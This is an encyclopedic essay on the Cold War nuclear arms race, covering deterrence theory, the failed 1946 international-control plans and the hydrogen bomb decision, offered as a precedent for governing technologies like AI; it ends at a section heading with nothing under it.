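# The Cold War nuclear arms race as a precedent for managing catastrophic technologies

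## Nuclear weapons and how deterrence is meant to work

In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between 1945 and the Soviet collapse in 1991. Each came to hold enough to destroy the other as a functioning society, and neither found a defence that would stop a large attack. They relied chiefly on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect retaliation whose harm would outweigh any gain. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but scholars still disagree about how much of that record is due to deterrence and how much to luck. People who worry about other technologies that could kill on a similar scale, such as artificial intelligence, now look to the period for precedents.

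### Bombs, missiles and minutes

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, either uranium-235 or plutonium. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, and in a dense enough mass the chain reaction finishes in about a millionth of a second. Engineers state a bomb's yield as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT, and killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945.

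A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb as its trigger. Radiation from the first explosion compresses and heats a second charge containing heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. The first full-scale American test, in 1952, yielded about 10 megatons (millions of tons), about 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Damage grows more slowly than yield because the blast spreads upward as well as across the city. A one-megaton bomb has 67 times the Hiroshima yield but flattens roughly 16 times the area. Partly for that reason, designers later preferred several medium-sized warheads to a single enormous one, and most long-range warheads today yield between about 100 and 800 kilotons.

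Three kinds of vehicle carry these weapons over long distances. Bombers take hours and can turn back. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from land, reaches another continent in about half an hour. A submarine can fire from much closer to the coast, and its missiles may arrive in half that time or less. The side under attack relies on early warning, a system of satellites, radars and computers that detects incoming missiles. Officers must then decide whether the warning is real and contact the head of government, who may have ten minutes or less to respond. Launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles before any enemy warhead has landed, must happen within that time.

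A missile launched in error cannot be recalled. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) contrasted this with the American bomber force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which crews would take off on a serious warning but return home unless they received a specific order to continue. If crews had instead been told to continue unless recalled, a single crew with a broken radio might have started a war.

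| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1945 | The United States tests a fission bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first fission bomb |
| 1952–1955 | Both countries test hydrogen bombs |
| 1957 | The Soviet Union tests an ICBM and launches Sputnik, the first satellite |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1963 | Washington, Moscow and London agree to stop testing above ground |
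| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 1972 | First treaty limits on the two long-range arsenals |
| 1986 | The world stockpile peaks |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

The world held about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the 1986 peak and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. Most of the decline came in the 1990s. Russia now has about 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China, the next largest, 620. These are estimates, since most of the nine nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their arsenals.

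The world's total number of nuclear weapons is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired earlier. The number available for use, now about 9,745, rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 weapons are on high alert. The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals lapsed in February 2026.

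### Surviving the first blow

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, called them weapons for aggressors, with surprise and terror built in. The strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this held only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear, since a government gains very little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own. He thought a good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. The military establishment had until then existed mainly to win wars, but Brodie famously concluded that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

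That conclusion meant the retaliatory force had to survive an attack that destroyed the cities. Brodie therefore wanted it spread over many remote reservations, underground where possible, with its own communications and a commander free to act if the capital was destroyed.

By the late 1950s many Western writers believed that if both sides had hydrogen bombs, war would be suicide and peace more or less automatic. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, thought this was badly wrong. He argued that deterrence depends on the weapons left after a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be used. A state therefore needs a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

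Wohlstetter described six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear to deter an attack. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy targets that shelters or evacuation may protect. American bombers looked vulnerable to attack because a squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years sat on one base, where a Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars could destroy it. Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker's cost advantage was at least ten to one, even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

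### Two hundred silos

A worked example shows what is at stake. One side keeps 200 missiles in silos, which are hardened underground tubes. The attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying its target, independently of the other. A silo survives only if both warheads fail:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

About 9% of the silos would survive, leaving 18 missiles on average. On these assumptions, the number would fall between 10 and 26 about 95% of the time. A third warhead per silo would cut the average to about five.

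On Brodie's reasoning, 18 surviving weapons should be enough to deter, because hydrogen bombs on 18 cities would be a catastrophe that no conquest could make worthwhile. Wohlstetter's hurdles make this less certain, because surviving the attack is only the second of them. If half the weapons never receive the order, malfunction in flight or fall to defences, nine warheads arrive, perhaps on cities that have already been evacuated. Wohlstetter also pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and that Soviet leaders might in some circumstances expect to lose fewer in a nuclear war that they started with a well-executed attack. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether the prospect of ten million Russian dead would be enough to deter.

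Missiles that deter a first strike in peacetime could fail to deter one in a crisis, because the decision depends heavily on what the attacker expects to happen if it doesn't strike. In peacetime, a leader who strikes first might face 18 missiles in retaliation instead of none. But if the leader is convinced that the other side is about to fire 200, a first strike that reduces that number to 18 can look like the way to save most of the country.

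The result changes if the defender also has ten submarines at sea, each with 16 missiles like the early American Polaris boats, and the attacker cannot find them. The attack on the silos now leaves 18 + 160 = 178 missiles, and aiming more warheads does not help against submarines whose position is unknown. Even the frightened leader would gain nothing worthwhile by attacking, since a country struck by 178 hydrogen bombs is hardly better off than one struck by 360. Submarine crews can also wait until warheads have landed, which removes much of the pressure to launch on warning. The submarines' weak point is Wohlstetter's third hurdle, because an enemy may jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that send the order. The United States has accepted that trade-off. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that of the country's roughly 1,770 deployed warheads, about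 970 are on submarine missiles and 400 on ICBMs.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) extended this logic to argue that if a safe retaliatory force keeps its owner calm, each side should want the other to have one too. The US Navy had to search for ways to detect Soviet submarines, but Americans might reasonably hope it would fail. Weapons accurate enough to hit missiles were more provocative than weapons that could hit only cities, which were in this sense defensive.

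Disarmament was not automatically good in this analysis either, because a smaller arsenal can be easier to destroy. Schelling supposed that a defender needed 100 surviving missiles and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one. An attacker would need about 200 missiles against a force of 200, but about 2,400 against a force of 800, three times the defender's total. Schelling called this a greatly simplified view, and its assumption that each missile carried a single warhead later mattered a great deal. In the silo example, the attacker uses 400 warheads to destroy 182 missiles. That is a poor exchange if each missile carries one warhead, but a very tempting one if each carries ten, because the attacker then uses up only 40 missiles.

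### The fear of being second

When both sides have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction. Wohlstetter compared the situation where neither side has this capability to a gun duel in an old Western, in which the only reasonable hope of living is to shoot first.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) describes an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears being shot, and so on. Schelling asked whether such fears could lead two rational players into a war.

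The mathematics is short. Let peace be worth 1 to each side and a war in which both attack at once be worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h*, which is less than 1, and suffering one is worth −*h*. Suppose there is a known probability *P* that the other side will attack for no good reason, through madness or mechanical failure. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as

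*P* < 1 − *h*

If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side can tolerate up to a 50% suspicion that the other will attack. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, a 10% suspicion is enough to start the war. This is the strongest reason for protecting missiles, because protection lowers *h*, the value of a surprise attack relative to peace, and so makes every false rumour less dangerous.

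Schelling was surprised to find no gradual spiral when rational players know each other's odds. Either the original suspicion is large enough to make someone shoot, or it is not, and further layers of suspicion about the other's suspicion add nothing. The spiral returns if the players are merely nervous, so that each one's fright makes the other more likely to fire. Schelling also looked for it in decisions that depend on an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or report a false one. Real governments were nervous and relied on imperfect warning systems.

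Weapons, as well as moods, can make a state fear attack. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to feel safer make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Wohlstetter's essay gives the example of the American plan to base Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, which was meant to reassure allies after Sputnik. The missiles were nearly useless for retaliation because they stood so close to Soviet territory, with so little protection, that they would probably not survive an attack. But they would work very well in a first strike. A Soviet planner could not see the intention to reassure allies, only a force that made sense if it fired first. Wohlstetter concluded that such a force would tend to provoke war.

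### Threatening a risk

If both sides build nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, striking first becomes suicidal, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a distant quarrel becomes hard to believe. According to the stability-instability paradox, the more stable the balance at the level of all-out nuclear war, the freer each side may feel to fight or bully below that level. Brodie expressed an early form of this idea in 1946, when he warned that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the crises from which wars grow. Hitler had made bloodless gains by exploiting other governments' horror of war, and the greater horror of nuclear war might let others do the same. The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan fit the pattern, though great powers fought wars of that kind long before 1945.

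Schelling argued that a government can threaten something short of suicide. Someone in a rowboat who wants his companion to row can't believably threaten to tip the boat over and drown them both, but he can believably threaten to rock it so that it might tip over. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and it works because the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands. Troops sent down a blocked road to Berlin might be far too few to win but could still frighten Moscow, because neither government could be sure of stopping the shooting once it started.

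Brinkmanship means pressing a rival to yield by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. Schelling rejected the picture of a cliff edge where a leader looks down and decides whether to jump. The brink is a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, and nobody on it knows exactly where a foot will slide. A simple condition describes how long a side should stay there. It stands firm while

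chance of war × cost of war < cost of yielding

If a side would lose 100 units in a war and 5 by yielding, it should hold out until the chance of war reaches 5%. A rival that would lose the same in a war but 10 by yielding can hold out until 10%. The side with more at stake in the quarrel therefore has the advantage, even if it has fewer warheads. If both sides knew all these numbers, the one with less at stake would yield at once and there would be no crisis. Because they don't, each side raises the risk of war to find out how much risk the other will accept.

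The condition is crude because it leaves out what a side stands to win if its rival gives way first, which makes holding on even more attractive. It also does not show how risk accumulates. A 1% chance of war each week adds up to nearly 5% after five weeks. Schelling observed that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe, and likewise a peaceful ending does not show that the risk of war was small.

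This idea is in some tension with the paradox it is supposed to answer. If small wars can escalate into large ones, then small wars are dangerous, and nuclear weapons deter them more than the paradox suggests. But they do so only because control is imperfect. If arsenals were perfectly safe and governments perfectly steady, there would be no risk of accidental escalation for brinkmanship to exploit.

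The main objection to deterrence theory is that it assumes informed leaders in full control of their forces. The brinkmanship condition cannot guide a leader who thinks the chance of war is 2% when it is 20%, or who does not know what a submarine captain or a radar crew is doing. Schelling saw much of this, and wrote that decisions in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and on officers acting with delegated authority. But he mostly treated imperfect control as a source of pressure on the enemy that a government might increase or reduce. Wohlstetter was more uneasy about it. Measures that protect a force from deliberate attack, such as keeping it on alert and scattering it widely, also make an accidental war more likely. Brodie's remote commander, free to fire once the capital is destroyed, is a safeguard against a first strike but also one more person who could make a mistake.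 How much leaders actually knew and controlled is best documented for the Cuban crisis of 1962 and the false alarms that came after it.

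## The failed plan for international control, 1944–1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up if every country, itself included, handed the dangerous parts of its atomic industry to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and made its own proposal, which the United States rejected. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

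### From Bohr's appeals to a commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was arguing for joint control in 1944, a year before the first nuclear test. He met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations before an arms race began. Little came of it, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Churchill considered Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but its main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

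Bohr had not explained how international control would work, but Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, worked out some of the steps. In September 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and that too much secrecy could start a race with the Soviet Union. In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries first share basic science and then admit United Nations inspectors. Only then would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

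The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow that December. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets surprised the Americans by agreeing to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, but insisted that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards Washington.

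### A mine as a warning

The Americans now needed a plan to put to the commission. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, led a committee that passed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the former head of a government electricity company. Robert Oppenheimer was the only one who knew much about atomic energy, so he taught the others and then drafted most of the plan. The plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March 1946.

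In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the obvious scheme of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check, and unanimously gave it up. Most of the process of making fuel for power stations is nearly the same as that of making explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. One estimate was that a single plant for separating uranium-235 would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, which would annoy any country. The job would be too dreary to attract people good enough to do it. The security dilemma would also arise again, because each government would suspect its rivals of cheating and so have a strong reason to cheat as well.

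The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so an Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all the world's useful deposits of it. It would do the same with thorium, from which a reactor can breed explosive material. The Authority would run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also research atomic explosives, because an agency that knew less than the cheats would not recognise what they were building. Governments and companies could keep the work that did not readily lead to a bomb, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations. Barnard and colleagues estimated that about half of all atomic power would still have to come from the Authority's own reactors.

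Under a simple ban, the owners of an unfamiliar uranium mine could say the ore was for a power station, and an inspector would have to follow it through refinery and reactor to check. Under the Authority, no government could mine uranium for any purpose, so the mine itself would be a violation. The consultants called this a "red light". An unauthorised reactor or interference with one of the Authority's own plants would also be a red light. The warning would come at the start of the long process of making a bomb, while other countries still had time to respond.

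A government might also seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not expect to stop this by force, and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one state seized those within its borders, others could do the same. This was a kind of deterrence, because the aggressor would begin an arms race without a head start that made the seizure worthwhile.

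The plan's technical foundations were weaker than they looked. To let countries run their own power stations, the consultants relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing a bomb material with another isotope so that it would still work as fuel but not readily as an explosive. They admitted that a state could undo this, and guessed that it might need two or three years to turn one power station's fuel into a few weapons. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, soon attacked the idea, and it never worked as hoped. Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than anyone had thought, so controlling every mine was no longer workable by the 1950s. The negotiations had already failed by then for other reasons.

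### What Baruch changed

The consultants had left the timetable largely open, though the Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and finally explosives. In his covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. The consultants assured American readers that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead because the existing plants would be on its soil, a conclusion Soviet readers could also draw.

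President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal. His speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead."

Baruch kept the Authority but made it smaller, leaving mining and refining to private industry. This probably weakened the warning system, because inspectors would again have to check whether a lawful mine was sending its ore to the right place. His best-known change was to demand swift and certain punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. Acheson's group had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

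The clause removing the veto did more harm than good. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations and was bound to see its removal as a threat. The United States would have gained little from the change. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, whatever the Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. But Baruch had promoted the clause so heavily to the American public that it became difficult to drop.

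### Inspection first or disarmament first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. *A forerunner of the NPT?*, a 1986 recollection by Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, gives the terms. All states would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty's ratification. Within six months, each would pass laws punishing violations as a crime against humanity. Each government would police itself, with no outside checks. Goldschmidt thought the plan amounted to American disarmament with nothing in return.

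Whichever side moved first would give up something before it knew whether the other would follow. The first step in Baruch's plan was a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones. The United States could then have withdrawn with its bombs and the survey results, and the Soviet Union could not have taken that information back. Wallace told Truman that Moscow had only "two cards", American ignorance of Soviet uranium supplies and of Soviet technical progress. The United States was asking for information on both before it decided whether to continue with the plan.

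Secrecy also protected the Soviet Union by making it very hard for American planners to find targets for atomic attack. Several American generals favoured striking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed that Washington tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even an honest inspector's map of those plants could have been used to target them. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as the deepest obstacle, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

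The Americans also had reasons not to disarm first. They were sending their army home while large Soviet forces remained in Europe, and they counted on the bomb to make up the difference. Gromyko's plan would have required them to destroy their bombs with no guarantee of inspections later. They had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and their lead depended much more on their factories and trained people, but hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the stockpile was.

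Neither side changed its position over the next six months. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union did not need to vote against the plan in the commission because it could veto it in the Security Council. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week before the vote.

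### Stalin's cables

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, with commentary by the historian David Holloway, presents cables from Stalin's personal files that show Soviet deliberations in the autumn of 1946. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to his superiors that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose any kind of verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin to approve an addition to the Soviet proposals that called for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that atomic inspection should be kept separate from inspection of other arms reductions, because the first would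 be permanent and the second temporary.

Stalin gave up almost nothing by approving permanent inspection. Because he did so in private, with no audience to impress, the exchange taken alone looks like a serious concession. But Molotov's stated reason for the change was that the Americans were criticising the Soviet position for leaving out control. The new bodies would also sit within the Security Council system, where Moscow had its veto, and the text set no deadline for admitting inspectors.

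The cables are good evidence that Stalin cared how the Soviet position looked, but weak evidence that he wanted a treaty. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and nothing in the cables suggests that he considered slowing it. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb." Holloway concludes that criticising Baruch while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative made sense for Moscow whether or not it thought agreement was possible.

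### Was there a chance?

Goldschmidt wondered in later life whether the West had missed a chance for agreement when the Soviet Union made an offer after the vote. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international commission whose inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants and investigate suspected violations. Governments would keep ownership of everything. The proposal was close to what the International Atomic Energy Agency later did in states without nuclear weapons, except that it would have covered uranium mines and the Soviet Union itself.

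Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues at the time that the odds of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Western delegates discussed the Soviet offer at only a few meetings, and in April 1948 they voted it down nine to two. They objected that periodic visits would miss secret plants, and that Moscow still wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began. Goldschmidt, who had helped write the rejection, came to think that he and his colleagues had been too attached to the more ambitious American plan to see the merits of a modest one.

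Goldschmidt imagined that if talks had been well under way by the first Soviet test, they might have led to a treaty that left the two nuclear powers with a small number of fission bombs each, before the hydrogen bomb arrived. He did not believe that either country would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He also suspected that Moscow may have made the offer because it was sure the West would refuse.

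Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure of 1946 had more than enough causes. Besides disagreeing over inspection, the American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Europe and Iran. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better policymaking in Washington would probably have changed nothing. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 and more accommodating successors took over, or one in which the two countries were equally strong.

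The cables support them on the full plan, in which nobody would have had the bomb. Goldschmidt's smaller bargain is harder to rule out, because the West never tried to find out whether the 1947 offer was sincere. Still, odds of one in fifty may have been generous. The Soviet Union would have had to stand by its offer once the West took it seriously, and the United States would have had to accept inspections it considered weak. Both would have had to happen within about two years and during the Berlin blockade. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but that Americans still had to ask why they had failed. He thought they should have approached Soviet leaders directly, at the highest level, instead of relying on the United Nations.

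### How Washington made its policy

If the outcome was so hard to change, the episode is more useful for showing how governments respond to a dangerous new technology. Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote with artificial intelligence in mind, find it remarkable that the proposals got as far as they did. International ownership of mines and factories inside sovereign states would normally have sounded absurd, but it became official American policy because the atomic bomb was so shocking and the world had just been through a terrible war. Much of the support was shallow, though. Some officials backed control because it was popular, or because they expected they could blame Moscow when it failed.

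Secrecy clearly made decisions worse. Groves controlled the information and usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Scientists who expected one within a few years could not openly argue the point because the rules barred them from sharing what they knew. The Soviet Union built its bomb in four years. In January 1946, US military planners drew up an attack that required 196 atomic bombs, about 28 times as many as the United States had at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked to learn in 1947 how few bombs there were.

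The experts' record is more mixed. Without Oppenheimer there would have been no detailed plan, and the scientists' forecasts were better than the general's. But they were poor at politics. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting and kept him at a distance. In early 1946 news of Soviet atomic spies turned opinion against sharing anything, and the scientists had no effective reply. Many of them were busy with a separate fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme.

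Zaidi and Dafoe describe policymaking in this period as muddling through, driven by short-term aims and bad information. No one followed a grand strategy. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. Truman chose Baruch to please conservatives and soon regretted it.

They caution that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the ending. They therefore put less weight on the outcome than on the many smaller moments when people took in new information and chose what to do. That makes their account of how secrecy affected military planning fairly secure, but it cannot show that less secrecy would lead to a treaty next time. Their evidence is also mostly American, because historians have had much less Soviet material to work with. Confusion in Washington may look more important than it was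 because it is better documented.

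## The arms race from the hydrogen bomb to the missile gap, 1949–1962

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about when most American atomic scientists had predicted, as the weapons physicist Herbert York recalled in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Few politicians remembered the forecast, and the news shocked Washington. Over the next twelve years the United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, armed itself against hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist, and adopted a war plan that would have killed an estimated 285 million people. In each case American officials knew very little about what the Soviet Union was doing.

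### The advice against the "Super"

American physicists had studied the hydrogen bomb, which they nicknamed the Super, for seven years without giving it high priority. After the Soviet test, a small group that included the physicist Edward Teller, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss pressed for a crash programme. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American bombs. The commission asked its scientific advisers for their opinion, and eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Robert Oppenheimer as chair.

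The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended producing more uranium-235 and plutonium, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. But no member would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb.

The committee thought the Super could probably be built, and gave an energetic programme a better than even chance of success within five years. Its members worried that nobody could explore the idea without building the weapon, because only a full-scale test would show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, its power would have no limit, since designers could keep adding deuterium, a cheap, heavy form of hydrogen. A bomb carried by aircraft might devastate hundreds of square miles, and one carried by ship could be larger still. The committee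 could not tell whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They believed its only real use was to kill vast numbers of civilians, so it might become "a weapon of genocide", and they feared that radioactivity from even a few explosions could have global effects. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter it from doing so. If the Soviet Union ever used the weapon, they believed, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super. They also argued that restraint would set an example that might limit how destructive wars became.

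The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language, calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." But they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. Such a pledge could work without inspectors, because any country developing the bomb would have to test it, and others could probably detect the test from outside its borders. This avoided the dispute over inspection that had helped defeat the plans of 1946.

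The commissioners were split over the hydrogen bomb, and their chairman sent President Truman their separate views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal and two others opposed the project. One of the two, the physicist Henry Smyth, pointed out that a decision not to build the bomb would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and proceed with the bomb if that failed. Dean thought a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and frighten Western Europe. All five agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop the hydrogen bomb about as fast as the United States, and that it might add little to the area American forces could destroy by 1956, compared with making more fission bombs.

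The Joint Chiefs of Staff made the bluntest case for developing the hydrogen bomb in *The United States Military Position with Respect to the Development* (1949). They considered it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. The Chiefs wrote that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it, and that an American hydrogen bomb might deter war and would make better use of scarce uranium ore. They believed these points decisively outweighed the moral objections.

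Neither side was counting on Soviet restraint, but they disagreed, mainly about whether the United States could tolerate the Soviet Union getting the hydrogen bomb first. Oppenheimer's group thought it could, because it had plenty of atomic bombs, and the Joint Chiefs thought it could not.

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' views to Truman without going through the other two. By the time all three saw the president on 31 January 1950, he had made up his mind. An account published by Oxford University Press has him asking, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes.

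Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public that the commission would "continue" developing every kind of atomic weapon, and that this covered the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

### Would restraint have been safe?

The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device, Mike, in November 1952, and a version that aircraft could carry, Castle Bravo, in March 1954. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same general kind, yielding a few megatons, in November 1955. York, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories in the 1950s, used these dates to work out what might have happened if Truman had followed his advisers' recommendations.

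York assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example and pressed on. In August 1953 it tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. The United States would already have had a comparable weapon, the 500-kiloton pure fission bomb it tested in 1952 as insurance against the Super's failure. York thought the Soviet test would then have set off an American crash programme. With better computers than in 1950 and the results of the boosting experiments to build on, that programme would have produced a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

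In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet test still came in November 1955, so neither side would have been more than a few months ahead. That lead would have mattered little, because building a large stockpile after a first test usually takes years, and the United States had more factories. York thought the Soviet test would more likely have slipped to 1957 or 1958. Without Mike, Soviet physicists would not have known that a much better design existed and would have had no American fallout to analyse for clues. McGeorge Bundy, who became national security adviser in 1961, argued in the 1980s that Truman had also missed a chance by never seriously exploring a mutual ban like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed.

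Soviet evidence makes it hard to believe that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. The physicist Andrei Sakharov began work in October 1948, fifteen months before Truman's announcement, on a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, according to the Atomic Archive's *Sakharov's “Layer Cake,” Design*. The Soviets tested this bomb in 1953. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), by the Soviet weapons scientist German Goncharov, acknowledges that espionage helped the early theoretical work but says Soviet physicists arrived at many important ideas independently. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way.

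This does not undermine York's calculation, because he never relied on Soviet restraint. His more optimistic scenario is less certain. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the Mike test, hoping to find traces of the explosion, but a chemist mistakenly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The Soviet team may therefore have learned much less from the fallout than York supposed. The size of the explosion was still a strong hint, because the layered design could hold only a limited amount of fusion fuel, as the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* explains. Anyone who wanted a 10-megaton bomb needed a different design.

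York may also have been too confident about when the Americans would have caught up. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the design that made the Super work in 1951, while their colleagues were finishing calculations for an experiment that the United States had added in response to the first Soviet test. Without the crash programme, that experiment might not have existed, and nobody can be sure that the design would have been found by 1955. But even if the Soviet Union had led by a year or two, the United States could already destroy Soviet cities with fission bombs, so York seems right that restraint would probably have done little harm to American security. It is much less clear that restraint would have gained anything. York's best hope was that the superbomb would be delayed until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to do without it, and he gave that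 much less than an even chance.

Truman could not have made this calculation, because it depends on Soviet test dates that nobody knew in 1950. The next dispute was also about Soviet progress, and American officials again had very few facts.

### The bombers and missiles that never came

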